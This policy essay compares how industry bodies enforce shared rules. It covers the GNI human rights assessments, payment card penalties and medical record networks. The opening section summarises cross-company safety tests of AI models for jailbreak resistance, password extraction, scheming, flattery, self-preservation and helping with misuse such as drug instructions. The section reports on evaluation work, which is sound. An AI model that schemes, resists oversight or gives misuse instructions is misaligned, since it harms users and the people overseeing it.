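OpenAI (2025) examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface and compared them with four of its own models. It tested four kinds of behaviour:

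- **Following the right instructions.** The Claude models were the best at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3. They also matched o3's perfect score in a test of whether a model would reveal a secret password.
- **Resisting jailbreaks.** The Claude models generally did worse than o3 and o4-mini, though in one scenario Claude drew level with o3 after OpenAI allowed for errors by its automatic grader.
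- **Avoiding false statements.** The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made more false statements.
- **Scheming.** In tests of whether models would act deceptively in pursuit of a goal, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models for traits including flattery of users, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine oversight. Anthropic found none of the models seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). The o3 model behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

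Both companies published unflattering findings about a competitor, and OpenAI also published some about itself. Rivals make capable inspectors because they know how such models fail, and some of Anthropic's tests covered situations that OpenAI said it did not normally examine. The comparisons were rough, partly because OpenAI had developed some of its prompts by attacking its own models, so those prompts may have missed weaknesses in the Claude models. OpenAI warned readers against drawing sweeping conclusions.

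The exercise still fell well short of a shared audit. The two companies had not agreed on a standard that a model could fail, and neither could have stopped the other from selling a model. They tested models already on the market, and OpenAI had launched a newer one, GPT-5, before the results appeared. A test through a public interface also cannot show how a company guards its model weights, whether it follows its own safety framework, or what it plans to release next. The two rivals were also judging each other, which might tempt both to be lenient. The other four members of the Forum took no part.

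### How GNI assesses a company

GNI has run formal assessments for more than a decade. Companies, human rights groups, investors and academics set it up in 2008. Its member companies promise to respect users' privacy and free expression when a government asks them to hand over data, remove content or restrict communications. Each company reports on itself after a year of membership, then undergoes an independent assessment every two to three years.

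The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) describes a two-part assessment. The assessor first reviews the company's policies and procedures using a standard list of questions, then examines real cases, usually eight, to see whether the company followed those procedures. GNI suggests that four of the cases concern particular government demands and at least two concern the company's own checks on human rights risks.

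The company chooses its assessor from a pool of organisations that GNI has accredited, negotiates the fee and pays it. This gives the assessor a reason to please the company, which could hire a different assessor next time. GNI limits the problem by setting standards of independence and competence, and by requiring every assessor to sign a contract that GNI can end after a serious violation. If another member doubts that an assessor is independent, GNI's board can decide the question by simple majority.

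A company may also draft most of the answers and case studies. The assessor must then verify them by asking for more evidence or interviewing staff, and remains responsible for the report. Members from outside the companies propose cases, but the company and its assessor make the final selection. If they reject a proposed case, the assessor must list it in the report and explain why, so the other members will notice if a company avoids an embarrassing case.

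The assessor sees confidential material but may not see everything relevant. A company may withhold information because of a legal ban, lawyer-client privilege, users' privacy, a contract or competitive concerns. It must tell the assessor what kinds of information it is withholding, and the assessor must state whether the gaps materially affected the assessment. Before anyone at GNI reads the report, the company has two chances to correct errors and remove confidential information. Reviewers then read the report on a secure website, where they cannot download or print it, and question the company and its assessor for at least an hour.

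A task force drawn from GNI's members, not the assessor, makes an initial finding on whether the company has met the standard, and the board makes the final one. They judge whether the company is making "a good faith effort" to put GNI's principles into practice and is getting better at it, so a company can fall short in important respects and still pass.

The Global Network Initiative's *Governance Charter* provides for a board of up to 13 members: six from companies, three from non-governmental organisations, two academics, one investor and an independent chair. A finding on compliance needs two-thirds of the full board, which is nine votes, and at least half of each group. The seven directors from outside the companies therefore cannot find against a member unless at least three company directors vote with them. Two of the three directors from non-governmental organisations can also block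 a favourable finding. The company under assessment does not vote.

When an assessment identifies a problem, the company must draw up a plan to correct it. If the company doesn't, the board can place it under special review for 120 days and extend the review for as long as the board thinks necessary. As a last resort, the board can expel the company.

These arrangements are stronger than those in the White House accord because human rights groups and a company's competitors read its GNI report and vote on the outcome.

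### Do the assessments ever fail anyone?

GNI found Google, Microsoft and Yahoo compliant in its first round of assessments, according to Access Now's *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments*. A later round covered 11 companies, including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Vodafone. The board made five recommendations in total to four of the 11, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech telecom companies make progress implementing the GNI principles*. The public record of these two rounds contains no finding of non-compliance.

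The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group that had helped to create GNI, lost confidence before the first results appeared. It resigned on 10 October 2013, after leaked documents revealed how the US National Security Agency obtained data from internet companies and weakened their security. In its resignation letter, EFF (2013) praised the exchange of knowledge between companies and human rights groups. But EFF later explained that the government had blocked GNI's corporate members from telling other members crucial information about its interference. EFF doubted that even an independent audit would uncover what a government was secretly doing to a company.

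The Global Network Initiative (GNI) published its first results three months later. *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) states that claims of lawyer-client privilege, among other things, limited what the assessors could see. The companies therefore received favourable findings even though the assessors had not seen some relevant evidence.

Other members left over concerns about the organisation's strength. New York University's business and human rights centre resigned in February 2016. In a letter to GNI, Labowitz and Posner (2016, *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*) said that GNI lacked the resources, staff and governance structures it needed. Human Rights in China, a founding member, followed in July. Its *HRIC Resigns Global Network Initiative Membership* (2016) stressed the importance of rigorously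 applying the accountability framework. Such members were the most likely to press for an adverse finding, so each departure made one a little less likely.

Critics can reasonably conclude that GNI's assessment is not much of a test, since no company fails it. The company pays the assessor, may draft the answers and can withhold evidence, and its fellow companies can block an adverse finding. GNI also asks companies to avoid the words "compliance" and "pass" when they announce their results. That request is fair because the process measures effort, but for the same reason the public can learn little from a favourable result about how well a company protects its users.

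The Global Network Initiative (GNI) defends its assessments as a way to improve what companies do. According to its *Foster Accountability*, they lead to candid discussions and constructive recommendations, and GNI describes the process as a way for members to learn together over time. Companies would be unlikely to discuss secret government demands in front of competitors and campaigners if their remarks might become public. In November 2026 GNI's director wrote about several open letters on AI oversight in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026). According to that piece, one letter, which GNI had helped to organise, holds that assessments work better when companies, civil society and academics develop the framework together.

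A perfect record is consistent with both views, because companies that expect an assessment may correct their worst practices beforehand, in which case few would deserve to fail. To distinguish this from leniency, outsiders would need to see what companies changed because of the assessments, but most of that evidence is in the confidential reports. EFF's objection is harder to answer. GNI's defence depends on companies being candid, and keeping the discussion confidential does not help them be candid if the law forbids them to disclose what they have done.

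AI developers could similarly cite trade secrets or national security to withhold details of their models from an assessor, and these may be the details that matter most. GNI's requirement that assessors report such gaps would be worth copying only if a large enough gap prevented a favourable finding.

### What each body could withhold

A company that lost its place in the Forum would no longer receive warnings from its competitors, help write the industry's safety guidance, or have access to safety resources that the Forum considers too sensitive to publish. Withholding these benefits would be a strange way to punish unsafe conduct, because a company that stopped hearing about new jailbreaks would take longer to fix them, and the public would bear some of the resulting harm. The remaining members would also lose that company's warnings. If the Forum goes ahead with its plan to share information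 with outsiders, an expelled member might still receive some of it.

Expulsion from the Forum would not stop a company from training or selling models. xAI does both without being a member. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the three companies were planning a separate standards body, modelled on the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers.

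GNI can exclude a company from its confidential discussions and its joint advocacy to governments, and can end its membership. An expelled company may reapply after two years if the board is satisfied that it has fixed the problems. Membership is probably most valuable to a company that is resisting a government's demand and wants allies, but no company needs it to run a search engine or sell phone contracts. The main penalty would be embarrassment, which could be considerable if a group that includes human rights organisations expelled a company as prominent as Google. However, expulsion requires the same large majority as a finding of non-compliance, including the votes of at least three company directors.

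## Payment card networks: fines and loss of access passed down by contract

A shop that cannot take Visa or Mastercard loses many of its customers, so the companies that run those networks can impose a much stronger penalty than the Frontier Model Forum or GNI can. They use it to enforce a common security code, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), on businesses that store, process or transmit card data. Most of these businesses have no contract with the network companies. *PCI DSS and card brands* calls the standard a "private regulatory system" that companies must join to function in the modern economy.

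### Who is who in a card payment

Suppose a customer buys a pair of shoes with a Visa card. Five parties take part in the sale:

- The merchant is the shoe shop.
- The issuing bank gave the customer the card and collects the money from her.
- The acquirer is the merchant's bank. It pays the shop for the sale, minus a fee, and answers to the network for the shop's conduct.
- The processor is a technical firm that carries the messages. As the FTC (2006) explains in a complaint against one such firm, it takes the card details from the merchant and sends a request for approval to the network's computers.
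- The card network, here Visa, connects the two banks and writes the rules that both must follow.

Banks jointly owned Visa and Mastercard until the networks went public, Mastercard in 2006 and Visa in 2008. Before then, their rules were plainly a member-enforced code. The rules now look more like terms that a powerful supplier sets for its customers, although rival networks still write the security standard together.

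The card networks set a shared security standard through the PCI Security Standards Council, which is led by representatives of American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa. The Council writes the standard and approves the assessors who check compliance, but it does not penalise violations. According to the PCI Security Standards Council (2021), each network runs its own compliance programme and decides its own penalties, and the Council does not receive the compliance reports. Large merchants generally hire an assessor every year, while small ones assess themselves by questionnaire.

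The penalties reach the merchant through flow-down contracts. The network's rules bind the acquirer, which requires the merchant to follow PCI DSS and repay any penalty the network imposes because of the merchant. Visa has also told banks to make sure that any outside firm handling Visa card data proves its compliance and registers with the network.

### From a stolen card number to a bill

Banks often notice a theft before the merchant does, because they see fraud on many cards whose owners all shopped at the same place. The usual sequence is then:

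1. The merchant hires a forensic investigator from a list that the Council maintains. The investigator works out how the thieves got in, which card numbers they could have taken, and whether the merchant was following PCI DSS at the time.
2. The network studies the findings and decides whether the merchant broke the rules.
3. If it did, the network charges the acquirer. The charge may include a fine, but the larger part usually consists of "assessments", which compensate issuing banks for replacing cards and for fraud on the stolen numbers.
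4. The acquirer recovers the money from the merchant, sometimes by keeping part of its card takings.
5. The acquirer may also stop serving the merchant. If it does so because of a data theft or a breach of PCI DSS, it adds the merchant to a shared list of terminated merchants. Mastercard runs the best-known list, MATCH, where an entry normally stays for five years.

Acquirers must check Mastercard's MATCH list before they sign up a new merchant. They may still accept a merchant on the list, but many refuse, so a merchant that loses one acquirer can have trouble finding another. Mastercard does not verify the entries. In general, only the acquirer that made an entry can ask for its removal, even if the merchant disputes it.

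The fourth step works only if the contract between acquirer and merchant clearly covers the charge. After thieves attacked Spec's, a chain of liquor shops in Texas, in 2012 and 2013, investigators found that it had not been complying with PCI DSS. Visa and Mastercard charged its processor, First Data, which withheld millions of dollars from Spec's to cover the cost. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld a judgment for Spec's, according to Haynes and Boone (2019), the law firm that represented Spec's. Manatt's *Retailer Wins Lawsuit Against Its Merchant Processor* stresses that the result depended on the wording of this agreement. Processors could fix the problem by rewriting their contracts.

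Card networks largely avoid the reluctance to punish that weakens codes run by competitors. Visa does not compete with merchants, the issuing banks want their money back, and an acquirer that fails to collect a penalty from the merchant must pay it itself. Punishment is therefore likely once someone finds a violation. But the networks often find violations only after thieves have exploited them, which would be too late for a code meant to prevent a catastrophe.

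### CardSystems and Heartland

In May 2005 CardSystems Solutions, an American card processor, discovered that an intruder had broken into its network. The intrusion exposed about 40 million accounts, including as many as 22 million Visa cards and 14 million Mastercards, according to the Arizona Attorney General's *Terry Goddard Calls on CardSystems Solutions, Inc. To Notify Consumers* (2005). CardSystems had been keeping customers' card numbers in violation of network rules. American Banker's *Data Losses* reports that the company had done so since 1998, and that an earlier auditor had said its review covered all the systems that stored or transmitted cardholder data.

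In July, Visa and American Express announced that they would cut off CardSystems. Visa gave banks until 31 October to stop using the firm (InformationWeek, *Visa, Amex To Drop CardSystems*). Mastercard instead gave CardSystems until the end of August to demonstrate compliance or face the same penalty (Loeb, 2005, *CardSystems Solutions Becomes a Cautionary Tale*). The firm's chief executive, John Perry, told Congress that its future was grim and that he hoped Visa and American Express would change their minds (Mark, 2005, *CardSystems May Close Doors*). Pay By Touch bought the firm's assets before the end of the year.

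The government acted more slowly than the card networks and did less. In 2006 CardSystems and its new owner settled with the FTC, agreeing to an outside security audit every other year for 20 years. The Los Angeles Times' *CardSystems Settles Charges* notes that the commission could not seek civil penalties under the law it had used. Senator Dianne Feinstein saw the breach as a sign that the industry's self-regulation was failing, since a processor had ignored the networks' own rules, according to ATM Marketplace. She had a point about detection, because CardSystems had kept the forbidden data for about seven years, but the networks' punishment was fast once it came, and it ended the firm's independence.

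Heartland Payment Systems, the sixth-largest processor in the United States, fared much better after it disclosed a breach in January 2009 that may have exposed more than 100 million cards. It had passed its PCI DSS assessment in April 2008. In March 2009, Visa removed Heartland and RBS WorldPay, another processor that had suffered a breach, from its public list of compliant service providers. But Visa let Heartland keep operating under strict controls, with two years of probation to follow once it passed a new assessment, according to Electronic Payments International. SC Magazine's *Heartland again PCI compliant* reports that some experts wondered whether merchants risked fines for using a delisted processor, and that Visa said they did not.

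Heartland returned to the list on 4 May, less than two months after its removal. Its business had barely suffered. It processed $15.5 billion in the first quarter of 2009, up 17.4 per cent from a year earlier, according to Electronic Payments International. The financial penalties did more harm, beginning with a Mastercard fine over the company's response to the breach, which Heartland called "illegal". Heartland later agreed to pay up to $60 million to settle with Visa and its issuing banks.

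Two differences may explain why CardSystems lost its access while Heartland kept it. CardSystems had stored data that the rules required it to delete, which made its conduct look worse. It was also much smaller, processing about $15 billion in all of 2005, roughly what Heartland handled in a single quarter. Cutting off Heartland would have sent some 250,000 merchants looking for a new processor. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered more. If size did, AI developers would face the same difficulty in expelling a member whose models thousands of businesses had built into their products.

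### How many firms comply

Heartland disclosed its breach nine months after it was certified as compliant. CU Times (2009) reports that critics call a PCI DSS assessment a "snapshot" because it shows that a firm met the standard on the day of the check, and the firm can let its defences slip afterwards. The networks reply that a firm that does so has broken the rules, so its breach does not discredit the rules. American Banker's *Heartland Back on PCI Compliant List* reports a later finding that Heartland had fallen out of compliance after its 2008 audit. Visa said at the time that it had yet to see a company that was fully compliant when it was breached.

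The most widely used figures on compliance come from Verizon, which tests firms partway through the year, before their formal annual assessment. Nearly all of these firms had passed a previous assessment. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) found that only 14.3 per cent were fully compliant in 2023, down from 32.4 per cent in 2022 and a peak of 55.4 per cent in 2016. Judging by the percentages, the 2023 sample was only about 63 organisations, nine of which complied fully. Verizon attributes part of the fall to preparations for a new version of the standard.

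Most of the firms that fell short were close to full compliance. On average, firms lacked 4.5 per cent of the required controls in 2023, which was better than in most earlier years. But a thief may need only one gap, and firms did worst on the requirement to test their security regularly, which fewer than half met in full. Verizon also sells PCI assessments and advice, so it gains if firms believe they need help to stay compliant. The firms it tests are not a random sample of those that handle cards.

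Even with these limits, the figures weaken Visa's defence. If about six in seven firms fall short at a mid-year check, investigators who examine a breached firm will usually find a fault, whether or not that fault led to the breach. To show that the standard works, the networks would need to compare how often compliant and non-compliant firms suffer breaches. *Visa confirms RBS WorldPay also placed on probation* (2009) reproduces a Visa statement that PCI DSS "significantly reduced unauthorized access to cardholder data", but the statement gives no figures. In *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report*, the PCI Security Standards Council responded to an earlier fall in Verizon's numbers by saying that it does not enforce compliance and that the standards protect firms that maintain them.

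### Genesco's challenge to Visa

A merchant has few ways to contest a penalty. The network writes the rules, decides whether the merchant broke them and sets the amount. Genesco, an American shoe and hat retailer, was unusual in suing Visa over all three.

Between December 2009 and December 2010, hackers used software inside Genesco's network to copy unencrypted card data as it travelled to the company's acquiring banks, Wells Fargo and Fifth Third. Visa first fined each bank $5,000, about six months after the incident, according to The Fraud Practice's *Retailer Sues Visa in Attempts to Recover Fines for Data Breach*. In early 2013 Visa collected further assessments, which brought the total to $13,298,900.16. The banks passed the full amount on to Genesco under their contracts with the company.

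Genesco sued Visa in March 2013, arguing that it had complied with PCI DSS all along and that Visa had ignored its own conditions for holding a bank liable. Digital Transactions lists those conditions as at least 10,000 compromised accounts, a violation of the standard that led to the theft, and more counterfeit fraud than was normal for those cards. Visa had treated every card that Genesco processed over a year as compromised. Genesco replied that its servers restarted regularly and overwrote the log files that might have held card data, so hackers could not have taken all of it.

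Visa lost its motion to dismiss Genesco's case, according to BakerHostetler's *Visa Loses Motion to Dismiss in Genesco Case*, but the ruling decided only that Genesco's claims could proceed. Genesco's accounts for its 2017 financial year record a gain from settling litigation over the intrusion, so no court finally decided whether the assessments were valid.

Genesco's case supports the complaint that networks judge disputes in which they have a stake, but Visa's assessments exist to compensate issuing banks, which replace the cards and refund the victims although they had no part in the merchant's security. There is a case for charging the merchant, which controls the computers that the thieves entered. The merchant's lack of an independent appeal is harder to justify. The network's contract is with the acquirer, which has little reason to fight a penalty it can pass on in full. Genesco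 had to sue partly by taking over its banks' legal rights, and few small shops could afford to do the same.

### A penalty that needs no investigation

The networks have also used a simpler method, without auditors or findings of fault. American cards used to store their data on a magnetic stripe, which criminals could copy onto a fake card. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, so a copied chip card is of little use, but the shop needs a terminal that can read the chip. Merchants had little reason to buy one, because the issuing bank generally paid for counterfeit fraud in shops.

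From October 2015 the networks moved that cost to whichever side had failed to adopt the chip. If a criminal copied a chip card's magnetic strip and used the fake card in a shop without a chip reader, the acquirer bore the loss and could pass it to the merchant. If the shop had a working chip reader, the issuing bank still paid. The networks made some exceptions, such as for petrol stations, which had until April 2021 because their pumps were expensive to replace.

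The number of American shops accepting chip cards rose from about 400,000 in September 2015 to more than three million by 2019. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at merchants that had upgraded was 87 per cent lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. That figure excludes merchants that had not upgraded and fraud that moved elsewhere. A Federal Reserve study found that in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016. Remote fraud, mostly online, rose from $3.4 billion to about $4.6 billion over the same period, so total card fraud increased slightly.

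The rule was effective at changing merchants' behaviour. The record of each sale shows whether the terminal read the chip, so the network could detect nearly every sale made without it and had almost no need for judgement. The penalty also matched the damage, since a merchant paid only for fraud in its own shop. AI developers could copy this only for harms that can be measured in money and traced to one company. The rule also required the networks to act together, and in 2016 a group of merchants sued them, alleging that they had conspired to shift the liability on the same date.

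### Civitai loses card payments

Payment companies have also used their power over access against an AI business, in a dispute unrelated to data security. Civitai runs a website where people share AI models that generate images and buy a site currency, Buzz, to make pictures. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* notes that the outlet had repeatedly shown people using the site to produce sexual content without the consent of those depicted.

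Civitai (2025) says that payment processors told it in January 2025 to remove all sexual material or lose the ability to take payments. Civitai tried narrower restrictions instead, and that spring it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes, along with images of guns pointed at people. It also stopped users from earning money on content that showed real people, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports.

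These concessions did not satisfy the processor. On 20 May Civitai announced that card payments would stop on the 23rd, but the processor withdrew a day early without warning, according to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025). On 22 May the site said it would remove all models and images based on real people, even innocuous ones. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) describes this as a condition for continuing talks with other payment companies. Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, so pressure from payment companies may not have been the only cause.

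The number of users buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. In October Civitai launched a separate site without sexual content, where customers could pay by card through the processor Stripe. The main site kept its adult material and remained without ordinary card payments.

On the public evidence, the processor made the decision. Civitai wrote that "the processors ultimately decided" that the site was outside their comfort zone, and it did not report an order from Visa or Mastercard. It said that some payment companies class AI image sites as high risk, especially those that allow user-made adult content, even when it is legal. Tensor.Art, a similar site, restricted pornography and images of celebrities in July, also under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025).

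Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 bars transactions that are illegal or that Mastercard considers damaging to its brand. In summer 2025, the game shops Steam and Itch.io removed many adult titles, reportedly after pressure from payment companies. *Creative Freedom vs. Corporate Gatekeeping* (2025) quotes Mastercard's reply that "we allow all lawful purchases on our network". The networks may still have influenced the removals without ordering them, because a processor that would have to pay for a breach of a vague rule has good reason to drop a small, controversial customer before anyone asks it to. The networks also have their own legal worries. *Court* (McGrady, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled in July 2026 that Visa must face new claims that it profited from child sexual abuse material on Pornhub and related sites.

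Contracts that pass a rule down a chain of companies can make enforcement stricter than the original rule, because each company adds a margin of caution to protect itself. Civitai had no published standard it could show it had met and no neutral body to appeal to, and it lost access to card payments despite making concessions.

The leading AI developers would be harder to pressure this way, because their large business customers can pay by bank transfer, and a payment processor has neither the expertise nor much reason to judge whether a company has tested a model for dangerous abilities. Even the penalty against Civitai affected only that site. Its users copied the banned models before they disappeared, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

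## Health record networks: cutting off members accused of misusing data

In the American networks for exchanging medical records, the companies that police one another are often rivals, unlike Civitai and the processor that stopped handling its card payments. Membership lets a company fetch a patient's records from hospitals and clinics across the country, and a company that sells access to records has little business without it. The networks can therefore threaten members with a heavy penalty, but they struggle to determine which ones have misused data.

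### Answering strangers on trust

Suppose a woman from Ohio falls ill on holiday in Florida. The Florida hospital's computer sends her name, date of birth and other details across a network. If her Ohio hospital's computer finds a match, it can return her records without anyone looking at the request. The two hospitals need no contract with each other, because both have accepted the network's rules. The Florida hospital states in the request who it is and why it wants the records.

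HIPAA, the main US law on medical privacy, lets a hospital share records for treatment without the patient's written permission. It defines treatment as "the provision, coordination, or management of health care", which doesn't include a lawyer's search for injured people to represent. But if a company working for the lawyer labels its request "treatment", the hospital's computer receives much the same request as it did from Florida. A lawyer can also obtain records openly with a client's signed authorisation, but the hospital can then ask to see the form, a check that a false treatment request avoids.

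Carequality, one of the two main national frameworks, handles more than a billion documents a month, according to its *Statement Regarding Conclusion of Implementer Disputes* (2024). At that volume, nobody could verify each request. The Frontier Model Forum also relies on its members' promises when it limits what they may do with one another's warnings, though it has only six companies to monitor.

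### Who admits members, and who can remove them

Carequality is a non-profit founded in 2014. Its direct members, called implementers, connect to one another's systems using certificates that Carequality issues and a directory that it maintains, so records don't pass through a central computer. Some implementers make the software in which hospitals keep their records, including Epic, the largest such company in the United States. Others, such as Particle Health and Health Gorilla, sell firms access to records.

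Each implementer signs the Carequality Connected Agreement and must bind its own customers, called connections, to a second set of terms through flow-down contracts like those in card payments. Carequality relies on the implementer to check that a new customer treats patients, although the implementer earns money from the customers it admits. A merchant's bank also earns money from the merchants it admits, but it has to pay when one of them breaks the card networks' rules, whereas Carequality is not allowed to fine anyone.

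The second framework is the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA). JPML's *MDL 3193 Transfer Order* (2026), from the federal panel that groups related lawsuits, notes that private organisations created Carequality, whereas TEFCA comes from an act of Congress, the 21st Century Cures Act. A non-profit, the Sequoia Project, runs TEFCA from day to day under a federal contract. It admits large networks, known as Qualified Health Information Networks (QHINs), after an application and technical tests. QHINs sign the Common Agreement and pass standard terms down to their participants, which pass them on in turn. Health Gorilla and a subsidiary of Epic are both QHINs.

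The Sequoia Project can suspend a QHIN or end its designation, and a QHIN must suspend a participant when the rules require it. A federal rule published in December 2024 allowed a QHIN to appeal to the government against its own suspension or termination. Carequality has no equivalent government review. TEFCA membership is still voluntary, and the government has considered weakening one reason to join. King & Spalding's *Navigating Recent Developments in the Health Information Technology Sector* describes a proposed rule that would remove the "TEFCA Manner Exception", under which a record holder could insist that another TEFCA member use the framework rather than another route.

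Carequality's procedure for disputes has five steps, which Carequality (2024) sets out in its published decision on Epic and Particle:

1. The two members hold an informal conference.
2. If that fails, either can file a formal dispute, and Carequality assembles a panel from its other members.
3. The panel questions both sides in confidence, consults experts if it needs them, and recommends an outcome.
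4. The Steering Committee, which governs the framework, adopts the recommendation or sends it back.
5. Either side may appeal to an Advisory Council.

The committee can order a corrective plan, suspend a member or terminate its membership. A member may skip the procedure only if it believes another member's conduct will cause irreparable harm and it asks a court for an immediate injunction. *Epic v. Health Gorilla* (Keeler, 2026) quotes this clause in full because a later lawsuit depended on it.

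No implementer formally used the procedure in Carequality's first ten years. Carequality took this as a sign that the framework was stable. It may equally mean that members rarely looked for misuse, since a false request does a hospital no obvious harm.

### Epic's complaint against Particle Health

Epic filed the first dispute on 21 March 2024. It alleged that three of Particle's customers had falsely claimed to be treating patients, and that Particle had hidden its customers' identities behind its own gateway. Epic also said that Particle and its customers had taken more than seven million records from Epic's customers and supplied only 100,000. Carequality requires members to share records as well as request them. A clinic that treats patients produces new records, so a company that takes many and returns few looks suspicious.

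Epic acted before any ruling. Carequality's directory lists everyone entitled to exchange records, but Epic keeps a local copy and chooses which entries to include. By omitting a company, Epic can stop it from getting records from hospitals that use Epic's software. Particle accused Epic of suspending access for dozens of Particle's customers, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit*. Fierce Healthcare's *Carequality releases final resolution in Epic and Particle Health's data dispute* reports that in April three of them were flagged by Epic's 15-member Care Everywhere Governing Council, which helps Epic judge whether companies are providing treatment. One was Integritort, which gave legal professionals access to medical records.

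Particle filed its own dispute in May, arguing that Epic had invented its own remedies instead of using Carequality's procedure, applied arbitrary criteria to Particle's customers, and made misleading public statements about Particle. A panel of three people from other member firms heard both disputes. One of the parties objected to the panellists, but the Steering Committee kept them. The committee adopted the panel's recommendations on 29 August, more than five months after Epic complained.

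### What Carequality decided

Epic gave the panel the best evidence against any of the three customers, a video of a sales meeting. In it, one customer promoted its service as a way to screen people who might have legal claims, and demonstrated it by retrieving the records of a person in the meeting who was not seeking treatment. The panel could not tell from the video whether the request had gone through Carequality but inferred from the context and the speed of the response that it had. Particle watched the video several times, concluded that the customer had misled it, and ended the contract.

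A second customer admitted that its requests were not for treatment. It had been fetching records for patients who had signed authorisations and wanted to discuss their options with a doctor. This was much less serious than selling records to lawyers, but the customer had still misstated its purpose, and Particle dropped it too. Carequality barred both customers for 12 months and required them to get the committee's approval before rejoining. It extended the bans to any successor and to any other firm their owners owned or operated.

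The third case depended on what counts as treatment. This customer worked for an organisation that sent doctors alerts about their patients' diagnoses. Two privacy experts advised that requesting records for this purpose could count as treatment if the organisation was acting on the doctors' behalf. But the customer had also requested records for whole lists of patients before the doctors had a meaningful chance to opt out, and the committee thought those requests might not qualify. It kept the programme suspended until Particle obtained written confirmation of the relationships from the doctors' organisations. A rule that depends on the meaning of "treatment" can be clear in easy cases but leave careful lawyers unsure about a common commercial practice.

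The committee rejected Epic's claim that Particle had masked its customers' identities. A technical expert found that Particle had labelled its requests in line with the specifications, and the committee told Epic to stop asking other members to label theirs differently. The committee also found that Particle had checked all three customers before admitting them but had missed false information. Particle had to report its new directory entries and its traffic every month for six months, and a subcommittee would examine the files on at least ten of the new entries. Particle also had two weeks to remove any other doubtful customers without further penalty, which gave it a reason to look for misuse that it might have hidden under threat of punishment.

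Epic also had obligations after the case. The committee decided that a member may refuse to exchange records under its own rules if its criteria are objective and it applies them consistently. Epic's policy had no such criteria, and the company did not supply any when the panel asked. Epic had a month to write them, and for six months it had to explain any refusal of a new Particle entry.

Between January and mid-July 2024, Epic reviewed 6,450 new directory entries and left out 251, including 23 from Particle. The committee concluded from these figures, which Epic provided, that Epic was not treating Particle differently. But the decision does not give the number of entries Particle submitted, which is needed to compare refusal rates. Particle's rate would match the overall rate of about 4% if it had submitted about 590 entries, but would be 46% if it had submitted 50.

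Carequality lets members refuse one another, which largely avoids the problem that competitors are slow to punish. Epic can stop answering a company's requests without a vote, and it loses little by doing so. But how severe the penalty is depends on the size of the member imposing it. A company that Epic refuses loses access to records at a large share of American hospitals, while a refusal by a small software firm would barely affect it. Epic also competes with some of the companies it refuses.

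### Particle's antitrust suit

Particle sued Epic in a New York federal court in September 2024, arguing that Epic had used its large market share to crush competition in tools for payers, such as health insurers (Healthcare Dive, 2025). In its complaint (Particle Health, 2024), Particle called Epic's reasons for cutting off Particle's customers a pretext. It also alleged that Epic had abused Carequality's dispute process to slow Particle's growth and had tried to overload Particle's systems with large volumes of requests.

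In September 2025 Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald dismissed five of the nine claims, including those alleging defamation and a conspiracy to maintain Epic's market dominance. Three federal antitrust claims survived, along with a claim that Epic had interfered with a contract. Fierce Healthcare's *Particle Health's antitrust lawsuit against Epic moves forward* reports that the judge allowed the core monopolisation claims to proceed. She accepted that Particle had described conduct that could be unlawful, but did not decide whether Epic had engaged in it.

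Carequality found that Epic's refusals were generally permissible, but that did not protect Epic from this suit. A company that punishes a rival under an industry code may have to defend itself in court even if it follows the code's rules.

### The suit against Health Gorilla

In January 2026, Epic filed suit in California against Health Gorilla and several of its customers. Epic's co-plaintiffs were OCHIN, which supplies technology to clinics, and three health systems (Trinity Health, UMass Memorial and Reid Health). The plaintiffs allege that the customers posed as healthcare providers to obtain nearly 300,000 patient records, then marketed the records to lawyers seeking clients. The Sequoia Project's *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla* lists fraud, breach of contract and violations of the federal computer crime law among the claims.

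TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla* describes the allegations against RavillaMed, a company that says it manages chronic illnesses. It allegedly took more than 17,000 records from Epic's community in August 2025 and another 10,000 in October, while sending back far fewer. Epic again treated the imbalance as a warning sign. This time it also claimed that companies in the scheme had added clinically useless documents to the networks to appear to be treating patients. If so, companies could meet the requirement to share records by adding useless ones.

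The complaint also describes companies returning under new names. According to The HIPAA Journal, it alleges that after Carequality banned Integritort in October 2024, the firm's former chief executive co-founded another company, Mammoth, which began taking records through Health Gorilla. Carequality's ban also covered other firms belonging to Integritort's owners, but a chief executive need not be an owner, and Mammoth had entered through a different gatekeeper. If a banned company can return this way, expulsion costs it little more than setting up a new company.

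Health Gorilla denies wrongdoing. It says it suspended the connections as soon as it learned of the allegations and that the lawsuit relies partly on information it had voluntarily given Epic. It accuses Epic of using litigation to deter competitors. In its motion to dismiss, it argued that the complaint identified no false statement by Health Gorilla and showed at most that the company should have known about the fraud, not that it did. RavillaMed's lawyers said Epic was attacking smaller providers it saw as a competitive threat.

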